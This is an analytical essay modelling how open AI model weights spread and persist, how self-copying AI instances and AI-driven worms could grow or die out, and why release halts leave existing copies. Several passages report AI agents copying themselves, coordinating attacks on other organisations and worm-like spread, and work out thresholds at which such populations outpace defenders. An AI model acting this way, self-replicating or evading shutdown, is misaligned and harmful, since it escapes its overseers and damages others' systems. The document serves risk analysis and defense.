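One way to tell the two kinds of spread apart is to draw a tree that links each holder to the person or place they got the item from. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed structural virality, the measure that Laufer and colleagues later applied to the family trees of derivatives. It averages the distances between all pairs of members:

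ν = (1 / n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of members, and dᵢⱼ is the number of links on the shortest path from member i to member j. In a tree with 127 members, ν is 1.98 if one member supplied the other 126 directly, 8.4 if each holder passed the item to two others through six generations, and 42.7 if each holder supplied only the next in a single chain. For a broadcast from one member, ν never exceeds 2 however many members there are, so a high value cannot result from size alone.

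Goel and colleagues rejected two simpler measures. The length of the longest chain can mislead, because a huge broadcast with one long chain attached looks viral. The average distance from the root fails when an item passes down a long chain to a celebrity who then sends it to everybody. They acknowledge that their own measure also has a weakness, because it gives a high score to two broadcasts joined by a long chain. *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) proposes an amended version that measures only the distances from each member to its descendants, so the result depends on where the tree started.

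Goel and colleagues applied the measure to about a billion cases in which someone introduced a video, picture, news story or petition on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. They assumed that each person got an item from the account they followed that had posted it most recently, and estimated that this was right about 95 percent of the time. Over 99 percent of the trees ended within one generation. Among the 219,855 trees with at least 100 members, the median structural virality was below 3 even for the largest picture and video trees. Petitions spread more from person to person, with a median between 7 and 8. Most very popular items reached their size through one large broadcast, although people would have called them viral.

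Nobody seems to have drawn a tree of who gave model weights to whom. The family trees on Hugging Face record who altered which model. A tree built from the hub's download logs would have a structural virality of almost exactly 2 for every model, because the logs show each file coming from the hub, even if another user recommended it.

### The Bass equation

Without a tree, researchers have to work from totals. The standard equation for this comes from marketing. Frank Bass published it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), where he related the timing of people's first purchases to the number of previous buyers and tested the idea on eleven kinds of durable goods. For copies of an AI model, it can be written as

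dA/dt = (a + bA/M)(M − A)

A is the number of people who hold the model, t is the time in days, and dA/dt is the number of new holders per day. M is the number of people who could ever hold it, so M − A is the number who could still get it. The pull of the source, a, is the share of these people who take the model each day whether or not anyone else has it. The strength of imitation or passing on, b, is multiplied by A/M, the share of possible holders who already have the model, because a small number of holders can influence only a few people.

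Suppose that M is one million, A, the number of people who have the model, is 100,000, a is 0.001 and b is 0.3. Then a + bA/M is 0.031, and 900,000 people remain, so 27,900 of them take the model that day. Of these, 27,000 do so because of existing holders.

When b is zero, the number of new holders is highest on the first day and then falls. When b is much larger than a, the total follows an S-shaped curve: growth is very slow at first, then speeds up, and finally slows as fewer people are left without a copy. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses p and q for a and b, gives the time of fastest growth as ln(b/a)/(a + b).

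### Removing the source

Two invented models, Hubward and Handover, show how much the balance between a and b matters. Hubward spreads only from a source, with a = 0.05 and b = 0. Handover spreads almost entirely through its holders, who pass on the file itself, with a = 0.001 and b = 0.3. The table gives the share of possible holders who have each model if its developer leaves the source in place and if the developer removes it on day 7.

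| Day | Hubward, source stays | Hubward, source removed | Handover, source stays | Handover, source removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 30% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 14 | 50% | 30% | 18% | 16% |
| 21 | 65% | 30% | 65% | 62% |
| 28 | 75% | 30% | 94% | 93% |

If the developer does nothing, Hubward reaches half of its possible holders on day 14 and Handover on day 19. *Some Dynamic Market Models (2015)* gives the formula for this halfway time, and also the solution from any starting share, which is needed to calculate the spread after a removal. If the developer removes the source, Hubward stops spreading at 30 percent. Handover reaches its halfway point only 11 hours later than it otherwise would, even though 2.3 percent of its possible holders had the model when the developer acted.

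Handover is an extreme case because b stays the same after the removal. If its holders had only recommended the model and everyone had downloaded it from the hub, b would have dropped to zero along with a, and Handover would have stopped at 2.3 percent of its possible holders. If a tenth of b had come from holders passing on copies directly and the rest from recommendations, b would have fallen to 0.03, and Handover would have reached half of its possible holders on about day 131. The part of b that doesn't depend on the hub therefore matters most to anyone considering a withdrawal, but no published download figures separate it from the rest.

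### What early figures can reveal

If a newspaper reports that 300,000 people have a new model after a week, they could be 30 percent of one million possible holders, as with Hubward, or 2.3 percent of 13 million, as with Handover. If the source disappeared that day, the total would stay at 300,000 with Hubward but rise to nearly 13 million with Handover.

Daily figures help somewhat to tell the two cases apart, since Hubward's new holders fall by about 30 percent over the first week while Handover's increase roughly eightfold. But a rising curve does not prove that holders influence anyone. Even if they had no influence (b = 0), the curve would match Handover's if press coverage or support from a popular program raised the pull of the source from 0.1 percent a day to 0.8 percent during that week. A source whose pull changes over time can reproduce any pattern of growth, including the whole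 of Handover's curve.

In a real example from Twitter, Goel and colleagues drew a small random sample of trees, chosen to cover the full range of shapes. The least viral tree, almost a pure broadcast, and the most viral one, with a score of 34, had growth curves that were hard to tell apart. So an accelerating download count, like the one for Kimi K2.5, is weak evidence that a model is spreading from person to person.

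It is also difficult to predict how far a model will spread. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves that any estimator of M, the number of possible holders, that is right on average needs observations of at least the order of M^(2/3) holders. If M is a million, that is about 10,000.

The limit matters most when the source is very weak, as with a leak that starts from a few copies. If b is 0.3 and the source attracts one person every three days, the 10,000th holder appears on about day 31 and growth peaks on about day 46. Day 31 is two thirds of the way to the peak, which matches Baek and colleagues' general result for spread driven by imitation. Handover's source is stronger, and with the same M there would be 10,000 holders by day 5. Even this limit is optimistic, because Baek and colleagues assume that the forecaster sees every new holder and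 already knows both b and the number of people the source attracts per day at the start (a times M). Someone watching a download counter has none of this information.

They also found that the imitation rate is much easier to estimate than M. An early observer who trusts the Bass equation can therefore estimate how fast a model is spreading well before estimating where the spread will stop.

### An equation borrowed from citation research

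Scientific papers also attract a burst of attention that fades, and Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, used this parallel to describe how fine-tuned versions of a model accumulate. They took an equation that Wang and colleagues had developed for citations:

c(t) = m(e^(λΦ(x)) − 1), where x = (ln t − μ)/σ

Here c is the number of fine-tuned versions t months after the original's release, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as its input increases. Immediacy (μ) sets how soon growth comes, longevity (σ) sets how spread out it is over time, and relative fitness (λ) measures the model's appeal compared with others. Bhandari and colleagues set the constant m to 1. The citation researchers had set it to 30, roughly the number of references in a paper, which has no equivalent in fine-tuning.

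For example, with λ = 7, μ = 1 and σ = 1, a model would have 32 fine-tuned versions after 2.7 months, about 680 after a year and 1,096 in the end.

Differentiating the equation shows that new versions appear at a rate proportional to c + m, so existing versions lead people to make more. Growth ends because interest fades over time, whereas in the Bass equation it ends because no potential holders remain. The first equation assumes imitation, so a good fit cannot show that imitation happened.

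Bhandari and colleagues report that the curve fits most models reasonably well, but in their table they mark ten of the 50 models with the most fine-tuned versions as failed fits, including versions of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. They attribute the failures to irregular growth. All ten models came out in the second half of 2024, so they also had the shortest records, and forecasts would be most useful for recent releases. For another ten, λ was above 30,000, compared with 9 to 69 for the remaining thirty. Bhandari and colleagues treat such extreme values as a sign that the curve could not follow sudden jumps.

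Even the ordinary-looking values in the table give implausible results. For Google's Gemma 2B, the equation gives 1.9 million fine-tuned versions after a year and about a billion eventually, but the whole data set that Bhandari and colleagues used for downloads had 714,018 models. Their plotted curves do follow many of the observed counts, so there is probably an error in the table or in the stated units.

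They had less success with downloads. They began recording daily totals only in September 2024, so they lacked the early history of most models, and they concede that the equation does not fit these data well. They still used 20 days of figures to forecast that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of its release, by early April 2025. Lambert and Brand's total for about 1,500 language models, including DeepSeek's, was 339 million in March, just over a quarter of that forecast.

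### File sharing

People who have a copy of a model pass on the file itself through peer-to-peer systems such as BitTorrent, which is how Meta's LLaMA leaked. *Modeling and Performance Analysis of BitTorrent-Like Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Qiu and Srikant, 2004) describes how BitTorrent works. It cuts a file into pieces, typically 256 KB at the time. A user's program contacts a tracker, a server that supplies the addresses of other users, and downloads different pieces from several of them at once. The program also uploads the pieces it already has, mainly to the four users who are sending it data fastest. A user who has the complete file and stays connected is called a seed.

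*A Queueing System for Modeling a File Sharing Principle* (Simatos, Robert and Guillemin, 2008) models a simplified file-sharing system in which one computer has the file, many others want it, and each one that finishes downloading starts serving others. While demand exceeds supply, the average wait for the nth new server is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n download times, or about 7.5 download times for the thousandth. If a download takes an hour, that is 7.5 hours, while a single computer sending one copy at a time would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. *Service Capacity of Peer to Peer Networks*, by Yang and de Veciana, also finds that capacity grows exponentially when many people want a file at once.

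The exponential phase is short. When Simatos and colleagues simulated a million users, spare capacity appeared after about seven download times. From then on, the number of people who wanted the file limited its spread. Qiu and Srikant model that demand as coming from outside at a constant rate, so even in their model the file can pass between holders while the interest comes from a single announcement. They found that the average download time does not depend on how many people are arriving, so a popular file does not overwhelm the network.

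Whether the file stays available depends on how long people keep sharing it. Suppose users share only after downloading the whole file, when they become "seeds", and each seed can upload one copy a day but leaves after half a day on average. Each seed then produces an average of half a new seed, so the supply dies out. Qiu and Srikant show that sharing pieces during the download prevents this if demand is steady.

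Demand is rarely steady, though. *Measurements, Analysis, and Modeling of BitTorrent-like Systems* (Guo, Chen and colleagues) examined records from late 2003 covering more than 1,500 torrents (a torrent is the group of users sharing one file), about 550 of them from beginning to end. The arrival rate of new users fell exponentially. A torrent dies when nobody connected has a complete copy, and the average torrent lasted 8.9 days. The paper's formula for the lifespan is τ ln(λ₀/γ), where λ₀ is the initial number of arrivals per day, γ is the rate at which seeds (users with a complete copy) leave, and τ is the time arrivals take to fall by about 63 percent.

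If a torrent starts with 100 arrivals a day, τ is three days and seeds stay for half a day, it lasts 11.7 days and attracts 300 people, all but about six of whom get the whole file. Doubling the time that seeds stay keeps the torrent going only about two days longer. The original uploader can leave as soon as somebody else has a full copy.

A dead torrent is no longer a source, but in this example 294 people downloaded the file and most may still have it. Anyone who does can revive the torrent by reconnecting. The lifespans in the study are a poor guide to how long a torrent of a well-known AI model would last, because the average torrent studied had only about 102 users. People were still finding a torrent of GPT-4chan a year after Hugging Face blocked the model.

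Newer tools combine a hub with file sharing. Dragonfly's *P2P Accelerated AI Model Downloads* (2026) announced that its peer-to-peer download program could fetch models directly from Hugging Face and ModelScope. A company's machines can then share a model among themselves, which adds copies without adding holders outside the company. AI-Radar's *Noema Atlas* describes a network for passing weights between users' machines in case an authority restricts access to a hub. It lists the shutdown of Claude Fable among the events that had alarmed users, although such a network could not have helped them then, because none of them had Fable's weights. If such networks became popular, more of b would survive a withdrawal.

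### What the equations leave out

Applying the Bass equation to an open model requires choosing M, and the right choice depends on the purpose of the forecast. For a model as large as Kimi K3, M is far larger for stored copies than for running instances, but a single quantized version can very quickly increase M for running instances.

M, the number of possible holders of a model, also grows. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, nearly double the number a year earlier. Not all of them are possible holders of any given model, but if M doubled every year, it would grow by about 5 percent in four weeks. A one-month forecast could ignore that growth, but an explanation of why people were still downloading WizardLM-2 eleven months after Microsoft withdrew it could not.

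Another simplification is to assume that every holder has the same influence. Goel and colleagues tested this by simulating contagion on artificial networks of 25 million people. When everyone had a similar number of contacts, the results looked nothing like the spread of content on Twitter. Networks in which a few people had enormous numbers of contacts came closer, but still did not reproduce the variety of real trees. Accounts that repackage open models for popular programs are similarly well connected. Decisions to copy are not independent either, since one engineer's choice can put a model on 500 servers.

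In its basic form, the equation has no deletion, so A can never fall. Langrené and colleagues describe a version that subtracts a term for people who stop using a product. If δ is the share of holders who delete the model each day, the equation becomes

dA/dt = (a + bA/M)(M − A) − δA

Once the source is gone, and while holders are still few, their number grows only if b is greater than δ. The ratio b/δ is the reproduction number, the number of new copies made from each copy over its lifetime. Hubward's reproduction number is zero, yet the model reached 65 percent of its possible holders in three weeks. The reproduction number therefore describes how a model would fare without a source and is a misleading guide to how fast it spreads from a hub. If δ were 2.5 percent, a figure invented for illustration, Hubward's frozen 30 percent would halve in about four weeks.

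Langrené and colleagues cover extensions in which buyers move from one generation of a product to the next or choose between competing brands. These extensions suit running instances better than stored copies, because a person who switches to a newer AI model may leave the old file on disk for years.

The worked cases also have only one source. Suppose someone re-uploads Hubward two days after its developer removes it, and the new page draws new holders at half the original rate. Hubward then reaches half of its possible holders on day 23, nine days later than if the developer had done nothing. Known withdrawals have looked more like this than like a freeze, so a forecaster who sets a to zero when a popular model disappears from its official page will probably overestimate the effect of the removal.

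## Models of instances that set up further instances

When people spread a model, a hub can keep supplying new copies no matter how quickly the old ones disappear. Instances that set up further instances have no such supply, so whether their number grows depends on how many new instances each one starts before somebody shuts it down.

### Gains against losses

Suppose each running instance sets up g others per day on average, and a share l of all instances disappears each day because somebody deletes them, switches them off or stops paying for their hardware. If N is the number of instances, then

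dN/dt = (g − l)N

The population grows exponentially if g is greater than l and shrinks if g is less than l. An instance lasts 1/l days on average, so it leaves an average of g/l successors. This average is the reproduction number, R, and the population grows only if R is above one.

An instance that makes one attempt a day and succeeds a third of the time has an R of 3.3 if it lasts ten days, and 0.33 if the owner of its host machine finds it after one day. That success rate is roughly what Qwen3.6-27B achieves against a machine with a planted weakness. If easy targets are so rare that only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, R is 0.4 even for an instance that lasts 40 days, the estimated average for an exposed Ollama host. Nobody has measured either the success rate or the lifetime of such instances outside a laboratory.

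One successful self-copy shows that g is above zero, which is compatible with any R. If R is 0.5, every population eventually dies out, and a line that starts with one instance has two members on average, including the first. But if the number of successors varies at random, about one line in twelve reaches a third generation of copies. A chain of three copies, like the one that Air and colleagues produced, could therefore come from a process that cannot sustain itself.

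### The chance of dying out

Even with R above one, a line can end early because its first few members disappear before they have copied themselves. Let x be the chance that a line begun by one instance dies out. If that instance leaves k successors, the line dies out only if all k of their lines do, which has probability xᵏ. Suppose k follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent chance events, with mean R. Averaging over all values of k gives

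x = e^(−R(1 − x))

When R is 1.5, x is about 0.417, so the probability that ten independent lines all die out is 0.417¹⁰, or about 0.00016. (The equation also has the solution x = 1, but the smaller solution is the correct one when R is above 1.)

The Poisson distribution suits instances that all last about equally long. The growth rule above gives an instance the same risk of loss every day, so some disappear within hours while others run for weeks and leave many successors. This extra variation raises the chance of dying out to 1/R.

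| R | One line dies out, equal lifetimes | Ten lines die out, equal lifetimes | One line dies out, same risk every day | Ten lines die out, same risk every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | Certain | Certain | Certain | Certain |
| 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.00016 | 0.67 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.0000001 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

When R is 1.5, ten lines are about a hundred times more likely to all die out in the last column than in the third, although the average number of successors is the same. Lifetimes were very unequal in the scans of Ollama hosts, so the higher figures are probably more realistic.

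Whether the lines end independently of each other matters even more. Ten instances that run on one cloud company's servers, or that got in through the same software flaw, could all be lost at once. If the chance of that is 5 percent, the chance that all ten lines end is at least 5 percent, even if the table gives a lower figure.

### When instances work together

The models so far assume that an instance's chance of success does not depend on how many others there are. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) consider what happens if instances help one another in *Ecology of AI Agents*. They cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents set up a message board on the company's internal systems, shared what they had learned about security flaws and coordinated attacks on other organisations.

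Their model counts units. A unit is an active AI system, including its model, tools, memory and computing budget, that can help add more units. A controller and the subagents that work for it count as one unit. Copying weights to another machine doesn't add a unit until an active system there can also help add more. This definition covers more than self-copying, because a population can also grow by recruiting AI systems that are already running, or by using stolen account details to start a closed model on its developer's servers.

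In the independent case, each unit makes its own attempt during an interval of length τ and succeeds with probability p. A success adds κ units on average, and a fraction μ of the existing units disappears in the same interval. So

τ dN/dt = N(κp − μ)

The population grows only if p is greater than μ/κ, the loss divided by the gain, so R is κp/μ. The size of the population doesn't affect whether it grows, since a thousand units that fail too often will decline at the same rate as ten.

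In the cooperative case, all N units join in a single attempt during each interval. Its chance of success, p(N), rises with the size of the group, and a success adds κN units:

τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

To work out how p(N) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. If there are B options at each step, searching one step deeper takes about B times as much work. They assume that a group B times as large can do that work, so the depth of the search rises with the logarithm of N. They also assume that each small increase in depth solves the same fraction of the cases that still fail. Together, these assumptions give

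1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ units that somebody has tested, and β is the "collaboration gain". Every doubling of the group multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−β). The population stops shrinking where p(N) reaches μ/κ, which we can call p*. Substituting p* for p(N) and solving for N gives the critical size:

N* = N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − p*))^(1/β)

In the main example, a group of 16 units succeeds 10 percent of the time, p* is 20 percent and β is 0.035. Doubling the group to 32 multiplies the failure rate by 0.976, which raises the success rate only to 12.2 percent. The success rate reaches p* at 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463 units. Smaller populations shrink and larger ones grow, even though the individual units are equally capable. R is 0.5 at 16 units, 1 at 463 and 1.4 at 10,000.

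Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

If the effect occurs in AI agents, a laboratory could test 16 of them, watch the population shrink and wrongly conclude that 10,000 would be safe. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results on security-related tasks cover groups of at most 16. They recommend that developers enlarge groups gradually in controlled conditions and measure how the success rate changes.

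They call their work a "toy theory" and do not claim that any existing population is near the threshold. The figure of 463 comes from illustrative inputs and is very sensitive to them. The closest data they have are OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of writing working exploits for known software flaws. Fitting their curve to these results gives a β between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other inputs unchanged, the critical size would be about 1,800 at the lower value and 88 at the higher. They acknowledge that many other curves would fit three points equally well, and the test did not require agents to set up new units.

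The threshold is just as sensitive to losses. If defenders removed units 50% faster, p* would rise from 0.20 to 0.30 and the critical size from 463 to about 21,000. A modest improvement in detection could matter a great deal, at least if β is that small.

### Which assumptions the threshold needs

The result depends most on the assumption that a success adds units in proportion to the existing population. Crawley and Tanaka suggest that one joint success might open a shared gate, through which every unit could set up more units in parallel. Stolen credentials for a huge cloud account might do this, but breaking into a single server would not. If each success opened one machine with room for ten units, and a tenth of the population disappeared in each interval, the population could not stay above 100 even if every attempt succeeded, and there would be no critical size beyond which it grew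 rapidly.

A single joint attempt also makes luck important, which an equation for expected numbers does not show. Suppose that κ is 1, μ is 0.2 and the population is at the critical size, so that an attempt succeeds one time in five. A success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8, so the average stays level. But one success and four failures leave the population at 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or 74 percent, of its starting size. The average stays level only because a few lucky populations make up for the many that shrink. With these values and the other inputs from the example, a typical population would need about 7,800 units to grow. The difference between the average and the typical population is much smaller if each interval brings only small gains and losses.

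The third assumption is that effort pools perfectly, so that twice as many units do twice as much useful work. Crawley and Tanaka test several alternatives:

| How useful work changes with population size | Critical size in the example |
|---|---|
| In proportion to N | 463 |
| More slowly, as N^0.72, because units duplicate work | 1,714 |
| Levels off because of a bottleneck in communication | 550, but no growth at any size if β is below about 0.026 |
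| Falls in large groups because units get in each other's way | Growth only between 761 and 2,610 |

Units scattered across hacked machines would probably work together less effectively than agents inside one company's data centre, because defenders can watch or block their messages. A large group could avoid the congestion in the last row by leaving some units idle or splitting up, so the upper limit of 2,610 is less plausible than the others.

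The units also need to stay equally capable on average. The instances that Claude Opus 4.6 set up in the laboratory did not meet this condition, because they ran the weaker Qwen. Units can also differ in hardware. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an experimental worm that runs open-weight models on the machines it has taken over and uses those models to plan further attacks. A hijacked household device with no GPU can help the worm reach new targets but cannot run the models, so adding 500 such devices would not have the same effect as adding 500 GPU servers.

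Finally, the model holds the loss rate constant, although a larger population is easier to notice. Suppose p* starts at 0.20 and rises by one percentage point for every thousand units. In the main example, populations would then grow only between about 570 and 7,400 units, and larger ones would shrink back. If p* rose three times as fast, no population would grow. Crawley and Tanaka mention rising losses as a natural extension but do not work it out.

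### Hardware as a ceiling

Exponential growth also assumes an endless supply of machines. If only K suitable machines exist and each can run one instance, attempts increasingly fail because the machines are already in use. A simple way to include this is to multiply the gains by the share still free:

dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K) − lN

The population stops growing when gains equal losses, at N = K(1 − 1/R). It levels off at a third of the machines if R is 1.5 and at two thirds if R is 3.

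The table shows an invented population that starts with ten instances. Each sets up 0.3 new instances a day, and 10 percent disappear daily, so R is 3. The third column assumes 30,000 suitable machines. In the last column, defenders notice the population on day 30 and raise the daily loss to 40 percent.

| Day | No limit on machines | 30,000 machines | 30,000 machines, higher losses from day 30 |
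|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 201 | 199 | 199 |
| 30 | 4,034 | 3,358 | 3,358 |
| 45 | 81,000 | 16,000 | 594 |
| 60 | 1.6 million | 19,800 | 127 |

For the first two weeks, the ceiling makes almost no difference. In the last column, the higher losses keep R at or below 0.75, so the population shrinks even though most of the machines are free.

K depends on the model. The version of Qwen3.6-27B that copied itself in the laboratory ran on one data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, and Qwen3.5-122B needed two. Most such GPUs are in data centres whose operators have a strong interest in knowing what runs on them. A smaller or more heavily quantized model could run on far more machines but would probably fail more often, so a larger K could come with a smaller g.

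*AgentWorm* (2026) applies an equation of the same form to a different threat, a malicious message that spreads between running agents. The message creates no new instances, so it can infect at most the existing population, which the paper assumes is 40,000 OpenClaw agents. In tests, the attack succeeded 40 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the model. Multiplying these rates by an assumed five contacts per cycle gives a "reproduction number" of 2.0 to 4.2, which counts new infections per cycle, not over the lifetime of an infection. A second figure in the paper, which includes losses of 5 percent per cycle, is between 21 and 32.

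With those losses, the infection would settle at 95 percent or more of the agents. If operators cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle, it would still settle at 37 to 58 percent. But these projections assume five contacts per cycle, a number nobody measured. With one contact per cycle and the same cleaning, the formula gives an R below one for every model tested, so the infection would die out.

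### What computer worms did

For ordinary worms, researchers have measured both growth and loss on the real internet. Code Red spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software in July 2001 and reached more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, according to Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described its growth with the equation

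da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

where a is the share of vulnerable servers already infected and K is the number of new servers that each infected one finds per hour at the start. This is the hardware equation without losses. It fits the first outbreak well with K at 1.8. By the end of the day, the worm had nearly run out of vulnerable servers.

The worm stopped spreading at midnight, as its author had programmed it to, and came back on 1 August. This time K was only about 0.7. The program was the same, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers between the outbreaks. Moore and colleagues checked samples of the infected machines directly and found a slower response. Despite heavy news coverage, only 32 percent had the patch before the worm returned. The visible outbreaks did prompt owners to act, but many patched only after the second one, when the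 share rose to 64 percent.

A self-copying program can spread before anyone has time to act. The Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds at first (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*). It infected over 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and its own traffic clogged the networks it needed to spread. Many network operators blocked it within an hour, but by then it had reached nearly all the machines it could infect (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *Inside the Slammer Worm*).

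Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, provides the best evidence on losses. Defenders took over the internet addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions, so they could count the machines for years after the attackers had given up. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found the same pattern of growth, plateau and slow decline in 62 countries. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37 percent a year, or about 0.13 percent a day, which is roughly a twentieth of the rate at which exposed Ollama hosts drop out of view. National clean-up campaigns had no visible effect on the decline in infections, and nearly a million machines were still infected worldwide after six years.

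Asghari and colleagues also tried standard epidemic equations but abandoned them, partly because very different values fitted some countries' data equally well. Anyone estimating R from a rising count of AI instances would have the same difficulty.

### Where the comparison fails

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single network packet. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 GB, about 140 million times as much. Each copy in the four-machine test took about 54 minutes. At that pace, growing from ten instances to 10,000 would take ten doublings, or about nine hours, even if every attempt succeeded and no instance disappeared. Automatic defences would have ample time to respond, and human defenders perhaps would too.

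The old worms could also run on almost any computer with the right flaw. Many of Code Red's victims seem to have been office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server, and Conficker survived for years on machines that nobody looked after. The owner of a costly GPU is more likely to notice a large model running on it. Unwanted AI instances would therefore probably disappear faster than Conficker did, although a small model on a neglected machine might come closer to lasting as long.

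Hijacked hardware removes one of the limits, since each new infection by the worm that Guan and colleagues built costs the attacker nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises fifteen week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm copied itself to 20.4 machines on average and reached up to seven generations. The researchers had made the network deliberately vulnerable and did not try to hide the worm, so its success rate is a poor guide to how it would perform against a defended company. An expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* knew of no malware outside the laboratory that had copied itself along with a local language model.

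An AI worm could be harder to stop by patching than earlier worms were. Code Red relied on a single flaw, so a patched machine was permanently safe from it. The experimental worm devised a new attack for each target, and by reading published warnings it was able to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training data ended. Patching one flaw would therefore lower K much less than it did for Code Red. Defenders can still isolate infected machines and cancel stolen passwords, which raises the worm's losses and blocks new infections whatever flaw it used to get in.

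## Why a halt to releases leaves existing copies in place

"Stop releasing open models" can mean three things. In a publishing halt, developers publish no new models. In a hosting halt, hubs and other hosts stop offering a model that is already out. In a running halt, people who have a copy stop running it. The table shows the effect each halt would have on its own.

| | New models | New copies of a released model | Copies already stored | Running instances |
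|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing halt | Stop | Continue, from hubs and from holders | Stay | Continue |
| Hosting halt | Continue | Continue, from holders only | Stay | Continue |
| Running halt | Continue | Continue | Stay | Stop |

The number of copies would keep growing after a halt to new releases, because hubs would still serve the models they already have, including models from 2022 that software still downloads every day. Announcing a halt might also increase demand for a while, much as Civitai's ban prompted people to save files.

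A halt to hosting has to cover every host. Microsoft removed WizardLM-2 and the larger VibeVoice model from its own pages, but other people hosted copies on theirs. A halt to running the models is the hardest to check, because most instances are on machines that outsiders cannot see, and anyone who complied could start again the same day.

### The argument and its premises

The case that a publishing halt cannot recall a model rests on three premises:

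1. Many independent people and companies hold copies.
2. A copy works without its developer.
3. Anyone who has a surviving copy can copy it again.

People usually conclude that ending releases stops new models from being added but doesn't remove existing copies. This is true almost by definition, since not publishing one file doesn't delete another. The argument's premises are needed to support the stronger claim that people will still have usable copies years later.

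The first premise is safe to assume for famous models but doubtful for most others. Most models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and not every download left a copy behind. Very large models probably also have few holders, because few people can run them. Many users of open models, such as OpenRouter's customers, hold no copy.

The second premise is the best supported, since programs such as llama.cpp can run a model offline. Adapters are an exception because they need the original weights. Tse and colleagues point out that flaws in a popular open model spread to everything built on it. If a halt also covered corrected versions of old models, people who hold copies and developers who build on them would have no official fix for those flaws.

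Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that weights can be "downloaded, copied, and redistributed freely and indefinitely". This is true of the files, but they spread only if someone who has them is willing to share them. A copy on an offline drive preserves the model but does not make it available to anyone else. The surviving copy may also be worse than the original. Someone who has only a version compressed to two bits per weight can share it but cannot restore the precision lost in compression.

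*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares release policies mathematically and assigns an open release a one-time penalty because nobody can recall the copies. In that comparison, a later halt avoids the penalty for the next release but removes none of the penalty for models that are already out.

### The balance for one model

The number of stored copies of a single model, S, changes according to

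dS/dt = H + cS − δS

H is the number of new copies that people get from hosts each day, c is the number of copies that holders make per existing copy per day, and δ is the share of copies deleted each day. (The equation ignores the limit on how many people could want the model, so it does not suit the first weeks of a popular release.)

A hosting halt sets H to zero. From then on,

S(t) = S₀e^((c − δ)t)

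where S₀ is the number of copies on the day the hosts stop. The number falls only if holders delete copies faster than they make them.

Suppose that hosts supply 1,000 copies a day, and that each day holders add 0.2 percent to the existing copies while 1 percent disappear. The total levels off at 1,000/(0.01 − 0.002), or 125,000 copies. If every host then stops, the number halves about every 87 days. About 6,700 copies are left after a year, and the equation gives about one after four years.

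A single deletion rate is unrealistic, however. Suppose that 1 percent of the copies, 1,250 in all, belong to archivists and companies whose collections shrink by only 10 percent a year. After four years they would still have about 820. The most careful holders determine how long a model lasts, even if they are a tiny minority at the start. (All these rates are invented.)

A publishing halt would not reduce any of the three terms to zero, but it could change δ. People delete old models partly to make room for new ones. Without new releases, they would have less reason to delete the last good model they had, so its copies might last longer than those of earlier models.

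### Could everyone delete it?

Suppose that 10,000 people each have one copy of a model, and a campaign gives each person a 99 percent chance of deleting it, independently of the others. On average, 100 copies would remain. The chance that none would remain is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. For an even chance of eliminating the model, each person would need to have about a 99.993 percent chance of deleting their copy.

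The probability is that tiny only if the copies are independent, and many real copies are not. A company may keep thousands of copies on servers that one administrator controls. Several companies may rent storage from the same cloud provider. Many machines hold a model only in a cache, which software empties when it needs the space or when a rented server shuts down. A hub that closes one account can remove hundreds of re-uploads at once.

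For example, *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the programming tool company Cursor, describes running a model during training on clusters of machines in the United States and Europe. Each cluster rebuilt the weights from files in one shared storage account. This put several copies on two continents, but all of them depended on one company's decisions.

The table keeps the 10,000 copies and the 99 percent deletion rate but groups the copies so that one decision deletes a whole group.

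| Independent decisions | Copies per decision | Expected copies left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 2 in 10⁴⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 37% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

The expected number of surviving copies is the same in every row, but the risk of losing them all depends on the number of separate decisions. With about 460 decisions, that risk is already below 1 percent.

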